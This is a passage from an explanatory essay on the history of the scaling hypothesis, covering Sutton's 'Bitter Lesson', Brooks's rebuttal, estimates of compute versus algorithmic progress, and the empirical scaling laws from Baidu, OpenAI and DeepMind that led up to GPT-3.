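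Sutton noted that vision researchers had discarded edge detectors and SIFT for networks that built in only convolution and certain invariances, and that these networks performed much better.

Sutton chose his four cases with hindsight, and all of them have a clear measure of success. He did not count the general methods that failed to improve with more compute, so the cases cannot show how often his rule would have misled a researcher at the time.

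People often cite "The Bitter Lesson" in support of the scaling hypothesis, but Sutton never wrote that enlarging neural networks would produce general intelligence. He said that researchers still had to build the methods by which a program discovers things. His lesson also applies to Deep Blue, which had no neural network and learned very little. Someone who holds the weak scaling hypothesis could agree with every step of his argument.

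### Sutton on language models

Sutton is doubtful about large language models, the systems that made the scaling hypothesis famous. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they exploit massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, having done well early on with human knowledge before losing to a more scalable method.

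Sutton also objected that a language model learns what a person would say but has no goal in the world against which its answers could be checked. Patel suggested that a model could learn from text first and from experience afterward. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be knowledge about some truth, and that without a goal there is no truth for the text to give hints about.

Developers train models in the order Patel suggested. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a first stage in which the model learns from text and a second stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve science problems, among other things. The second stage can supply the right answers that Sutton found missing, for instance by checking whether a program runs. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Sutton and AlphaGo project leader David Silver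 praised in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), also began with human work. It studied around 100,000 mathematical proofs by people before generating about 100 million more. Text has evidently been a useful starting point, though a system that learned without it might do better in the long run, as AlphaGo Zero did.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that deep learning had moved the human work elsewhere, since people still had to design a suitable network for most problems, decide how to train it, and collect and label the data. He called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work.

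His best example was convolution, which Sutton had treated as a minor ingredient. Applying the same filters everywhere builds in the knowledge that an object can appear in any part of the picture. Brooks thought that making the network learn this as well would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Because AlexNet's first layer reuses its 96 filters across the image, it needs only 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 filter weights (the 3 is for red, green and blue). If every unit in the layer had its own weight for every number in the image, the layer would need about 40 billion.

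Brooks also thought networks suffered from the lack of knowledge that people had left out. He described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red, but the color a camera records depends on the light, and the network had not learned to allow for this from tens of millions of training images. Engineers could collect more images, but Brooks counted that as building in knowledge too.

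His remaining objections were about resources. People can learn from a handful of examples, while networks may need millions. Training had become too expensive for most universities, chips were improving more slowly, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20. Brooks concluded that researchers should judge a method by all the resources it requires, including human ingenuity.

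Brooks was right that people had built something important into these networks, and Sutton acknowledged this by naming convolution. Sutton's lesson still holds if it is about how much researchers build in. SIFT specified in advance the 128 measurements to take from each image patch. Convolution builds in only the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in another, and the patterns themselves are learned in training. As the first commenter on Brooks's post said, built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones.

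Later work showed that even convolution was partly a substitute for data. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer, the kind of network used in GPT-3. Their model had very little built-in knowledge of images. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million contest images, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. Trained first on 300 million images, it did better than they did. This is the pattern Sutton described, but it also supports Brooks, because few laboratories had 300 million labeled images.

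Brooks's point about cost has also held up. The compute for recent models came from much higher spending as well as falling prices. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sutton's argument relied on computing getting cheaper over decades, and no company can keep quadrupling its spending for that long.

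### Did computer vision learn the lesson?

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, looked for the effects of this change in papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They sampled about 200 papers from each year between 2005 and 2024 and had three language models score the titles and abstracts on five principles taken from Sutton's essay, including reliance on learning, reliance on search and ability to benefit from more compute. They then compared the scores with each paper's citation count.

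From 2005 to 2012, a paper's score for learning had no statistically significant link with its citations once the other four scores were taken into account. From 2013, the year after AlexNet, to 2019, the link was significant and positive every year. In 2016, each extra point out of ten was associated with nearly twice as many citations. From 2016 to 2021, papers that scored higher on search received fewer citations, so computer vision seems to have embraced learning but not search, the other of Sutton's two general methods.

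Citations show what researchers found useful or fashionable, which may differ from what worked best. The five scores also overlap heavily, and Yousefi and Collins had no human ratings to check them against. But the timing fits the usual story that AlexNet changed the field's priorities.

### Compute and algorithms

A more direct test is to ask how much of AI's recent progress came from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each model, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

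C = k × ln F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the number of operations used in training, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The constant k is the gain from extra compute when nothing else changes. To estimate it they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

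e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms and data would have produced about 0.3 units of that, a little over half, with no increase in compute. The estimate is very uncertain because k varied a lot between the three families. The yearly saving could be anywhere from none to a factor of 50, and the share of progress due to algorithms could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

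Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. But that limit is still about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3, and he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

These two views fit together because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by about 37% with the same number of researchers. Some algorithms also help more as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms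 cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves about 10% of the compute in a small run but 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. An estimate like Ho and colleagues' would attribute the whole saving to the algorithm, even though the full saving depends on the larger run.

The central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, which would not happen if progress came from compute alone. This is consistent with Sutton's view, since he never expected old programs to become intelligent just by running on faster machines. He wrote that speech recognition succeeded when massive computation was available and "a means was found to put it to good use". A better general algorithm is such a means, because it gets more out of every operation without anyone building in knowledge of the subject.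 But b also includes improvements in training data. If much of the gain came from experts preparing examples for particular subjects, it would be closer to the hand-built knowledge that Sutton warned against.

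## What had been measured about the effects of scale before GPT-3?

Sutton argued that methods able to use more computation work best in the long run, but he didn't quantify how much a given increase improves results. Other researchers had been measuring a related effect since the early 1990s by training the same kind of system on more and more data and recording how its error fell. By January 2020, four months before GPT-3, a team at OpenAI had fitted simple formulas that linked a language model's error to its size, training data and compute.

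### Learning curves

Generalization error is how badly a trained model does on examples it was not trained on. A learning curve plots this error against the amount of training data, and it usually has the form:

error = a × m^b + c

Here m is the number of training examples, b is a negative exponent, c is the error that no amount of data removes, and a sets the height of the curve. If c is small enough to ignore, the curve is a power law, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope b.

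Theorists had derived exponents of −0.5 or −1 for idealized problems. For example, if someone estimates how often a coin lands heads from repeated flips, four times as many flips will halve the expected error, so the exponent is −0.5.

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs trained classifiers on part of a dataset and fitted learning curves to the results to predict how each would perform if trained on all of it. Training on the full set was slow, and they wanted to drop weak candidates early. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft used up to a billion words to train programs that chose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", and the error fell roughly as a power law as the training data grew. Gwern cites their work as an early case of learning curves that cross, where the method that ends up best overtakes the others only with a lot of data.

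In 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu trained its Deep Speech 2 speech recognizer on varying amounts of recorded speech, keeping the network fixed at 68 million parameters. The share of wrong words fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. Two years later Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained vision models on 300 million images and concluded that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of images. Accuracy can't pass 100%, so this trend must eventually end, but over a limited range it is hard to distinguish from a power law.

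### The Baidu experiments

Each of these groups had studied a single task. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu looked for the same pattern in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. Their experiments used about 50 years of graphics processor time, with many running at once.

For each task, they took a leading network design, shuffled its training data and took subsets of increasing size. The smallest might hold 0.1% of the data, the next 0.2%, and so on, with sizes spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They tested every model on the same separate set of examples.

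A network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. One speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and another with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. The team therefore searched for the best network size for each shard of the training data and drew the learning curve through the best results.

They found power laws in all four fields, but the curves were much flatter than theory predicted. The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents if one ignores c:

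| Task | Measure of error | Exponent b | Reduction from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Word-level language models | Loss | −0.0656 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| Images | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Theory | Varies | −0.5 or −1 | 68% or 90% | 4 or 2 times |

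For word-level models, ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.0656), or about 0.86. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.0656), or about 39,000, times the data. The largest shard held about 400 million words, so halving the loss from there would have taken about 16 trillion words. That was far out of reach in 2017, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The translation exponent is less certain than the others because it is a projection.

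The contrast between words and images depends partly on the measure. The image figure counts wrong answers, while the language figure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model with a loss of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^4, or about 55, equally likely words. Cutting the loss by 14% reduces that number to about 31, and halving the loss reduces it to about 7. Even on the image task alone, the exponent changed from −0.309 to −0.488 when Hestness and colleagues gave the networks five guesses instead of one.

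They divided the curve into three regions. In the first, a model has so little data that it can only guess. Image networks that had seen fewer than about 25 pictures per category were wrong roughly 99.9% of the time, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The second is the power-law region. In the third, the curve should flatten as the error approaches c, because some labels are wrong and some outcomes are unpredictable even in principle. They reached the third region only on toy problems.

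### Better designs and larger networks

Better network designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Two quite different kinds of language network had almost the same exponent, as did two speech recognizers (−0.299 and −0.296). Changing the training algorithm for a model that predicted single characters lowered its loss by about 5% but left the exponent close to −0.094.

Model design still matters, because on a curve this flat, a small reduction in loss has the same effect as a large increase in data. For the character model, a 5% lower loss is equivalent to about 1.7 times as much data. A new design that cut a word-level model's loss by 14% would be equivalent to ten times as much.

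Hestness and colleagues suggested that researchers could save compute by comparing designs on small datasets and then scaling up the best one. This works only if the design that does best on small datasets also does best on large ones. That was not the case in Banko and Brill's results, or for the image transformer of 2020, which beat convolutional networks only when it had far more training data. Hestness and colleagues also compared only a few designs in each field, so they could not rule out that another design would change the slope of the learning curve.

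The best network size also followed a power law, and it grew more slowly than the amount of training data (m) in every field where the team measured it. For most of the word-level models, the number of parameters grew as m^0.69, so ten times the data required about five times as many parameters. For images the exponent was 0.573, so ten times the data required a network less than four times as large.

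They did not test the transformer, the design GPT-3 would use, which was then six months old. They also did not measure error against compute, though they inferred that faster chips would bring predictable gains in accuracy. They did not claim that a low enough error would produce general abilities. Their practical aim was to help developers decide whether more data or computing power would be worth the cost.

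### Adding model size and compute

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. With m training examples and N parameters, its main part is:

error = a × m^(−α) + d × N^(−β) + c

A larger network shrinks only the second term, so improvement stalls once the first term dominates. Similarly, more data shrinks only the first term, so improvement stalls once the second dominates. The full formula also covers very small networks and datasets, where a model does no better than random guessing.

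The Baidu team had needed a computationally intensive search for the best network at each scale. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead chose a rule for widening a network and kept all other settings fixed. They then used small experiments to predict the error of larger networks. For ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia articles, predictions from networks with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data were typically within about 5% of the measured error.

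Compute entered the formulas in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found three power laws, each of which held when nothing else was limiting the model:

- parameters N: loss proportional to N^(−0.076)
- training tokens D: loss proportional to D^(−0.095)
- compute C, spent as efficiently as possible: loss proportional to C^(−0.050)

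Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05)). Returns diminished steeply, but the trend was regular across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

The proportions of a transformer hardly affected its loss. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The type of network mattered more, because LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, did as well as transformers near the start of a passage but worse later in it.

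Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to allocate a fixed compute budget. For each tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about five times larger but only about twice as much data, because larger models learn more from each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice looks odd at first, since the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The advice implied that developers should train very large models and stop long before the models had learned all they could.

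The OpenAI team's results contradicted Baidu's. The team estimated that a model eight times larger needed only about five times as much data to avoid overfitting, while Baidu's exponent for word-level models implies about 20 times as much. OpenAI followed its team's advice with GPT-3, which it trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. Dario Amodei, who guided their project, made the same distinction in a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, saying that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures but had not known when a model would learn arithmetic or start to write code.

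### Later corrections and explanations

The advice to spend most of the compute on larger models was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but used about the same compute.

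In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI result and traced the error to three causes. The OpenAI team had not counted the computation in the network's last layer, had used too long a warm-up period for small models, and had not adjusted the training settings to each model's size. None of these affects the basic finding that loss falls predictably, but together they pointed developers toward models that were too large for their data.

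Hoffmann and colleagues also used a formula with the same three terms as Rosenfeld and colleagues. The OpenAI team had left out the constant c, although they knew that the loss could not fall to zero because language is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann's formula, which included c, gave an exponent for data of −0.28, compared with OpenAI's −0.095. A 2024 reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues put it at −0.37. At −0.28, about 12 times as much data halves the part of the loss that data can remove. The texts and models differed, so the exponents are not directly comparable, but the language curves probably looked so flat in 2017 and 2020 partly because the fits ignored c. If so, the 39,000-fold figure exaggerates how hard it is to improve a language model.

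Nobody has fully explained why the curves are so regular. Amodei guesses that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, so each increase in scale captures a little more of the tail. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore at MIT proposed a mechanism for the effect of model size. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In their experiments, this interference shrank in inverse proportion to the network's width, which would produce a power law for many kinds of data.

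Developers now report regular gains from reinforcement learning too. In an early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei said that scores on math contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time. These scores measure ability more directly than next-word loss does, but only on the tasks developers choose to test.

### How belief in scale reached OpenAI

Amodei had read Kurzweil by 2005 but thought AI was still far away. He changed his mind after AlexNet, and in late 2014 he joined Baidu to work on speech recognition. His group had plenty of data and graphics processors, and its job was to build the best system it could, whether or not the method was original. He tried adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and the results kept improving. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he recalled that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days"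 and at first thought the pattern might be peculiar to speech. But the Deep Speech 2 paper, which he co-wrote, reported a power law for data.

Shortly before OpenAI opened in December 2015, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and future co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this convinced him the pattern he had seen in speech was more general. He then saw the same pattern in robotics and in Dota, a video game that OpenAI used for research.

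Sutskever had arrived at his own view by 2011, partly from an argument about the brain. A person can recognize an object in about a tenth of a second, and a neuron can fire only about ten times in that period. He reasoned that a ten-layer network should therefore be able to recognize objects too, if researchers could train one that was large enough. His main doubt was whether they had enough compute.

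Shortly before the pandemic, Ilya Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the ideas behind deep learning had existed long before it succeeded. He said the field had lacked data, compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work. He did not think the skeptics had been foolish, because neural networks at the time "really did not work on anything".

Amodei wrote down his version in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". By his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the hypothesis was that clever new techniques matter little next to seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two ways of keeping the calculations numerically stable. He dated the document to 2017 but also said GPT-1 had just come out, which would put it in mid-2018.

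OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Chips doubling in power every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth came from developers paying to use more chips at once.

The post asserted that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many fields, but its data covered only how much compute developers had used. It also listed important results that had needed very little compute, including the original transformer. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the trend stalled almost immediately, with less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021. By Gwern's figures, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, which is consistent with that claim.

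Some of the influences on GPT-3 are well documented. All ten people who wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. In the earlier paper, Kaplan and colleagues cited Banko and Brill and described the Baidu experiments as perhaps the closest previous work to their own. But Amodei had left Baidu before those experiments were published in December 2017, and he says his belief in scale formed between 2014 and 2017. His recollections are not entirely consistent. He told the investment firm a16z that the decisive moment was GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2026 he said that he had given the idea only about a 50% chance in 2019.

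There is less evidence that the older predictions guided OpenAI's decisions. An addendum to OpenAI's post on compute refers readers to Moravec for the history of AI's early hardware, so someone there had read him, but it does not credit him with influencing the company's strategy. Amodei said "The Bitter Lesson" made basically the same argument as his own document. Sutton published the essay in March 2019, too late to have inspired that document even if Amodei wrote it as late as 2018.
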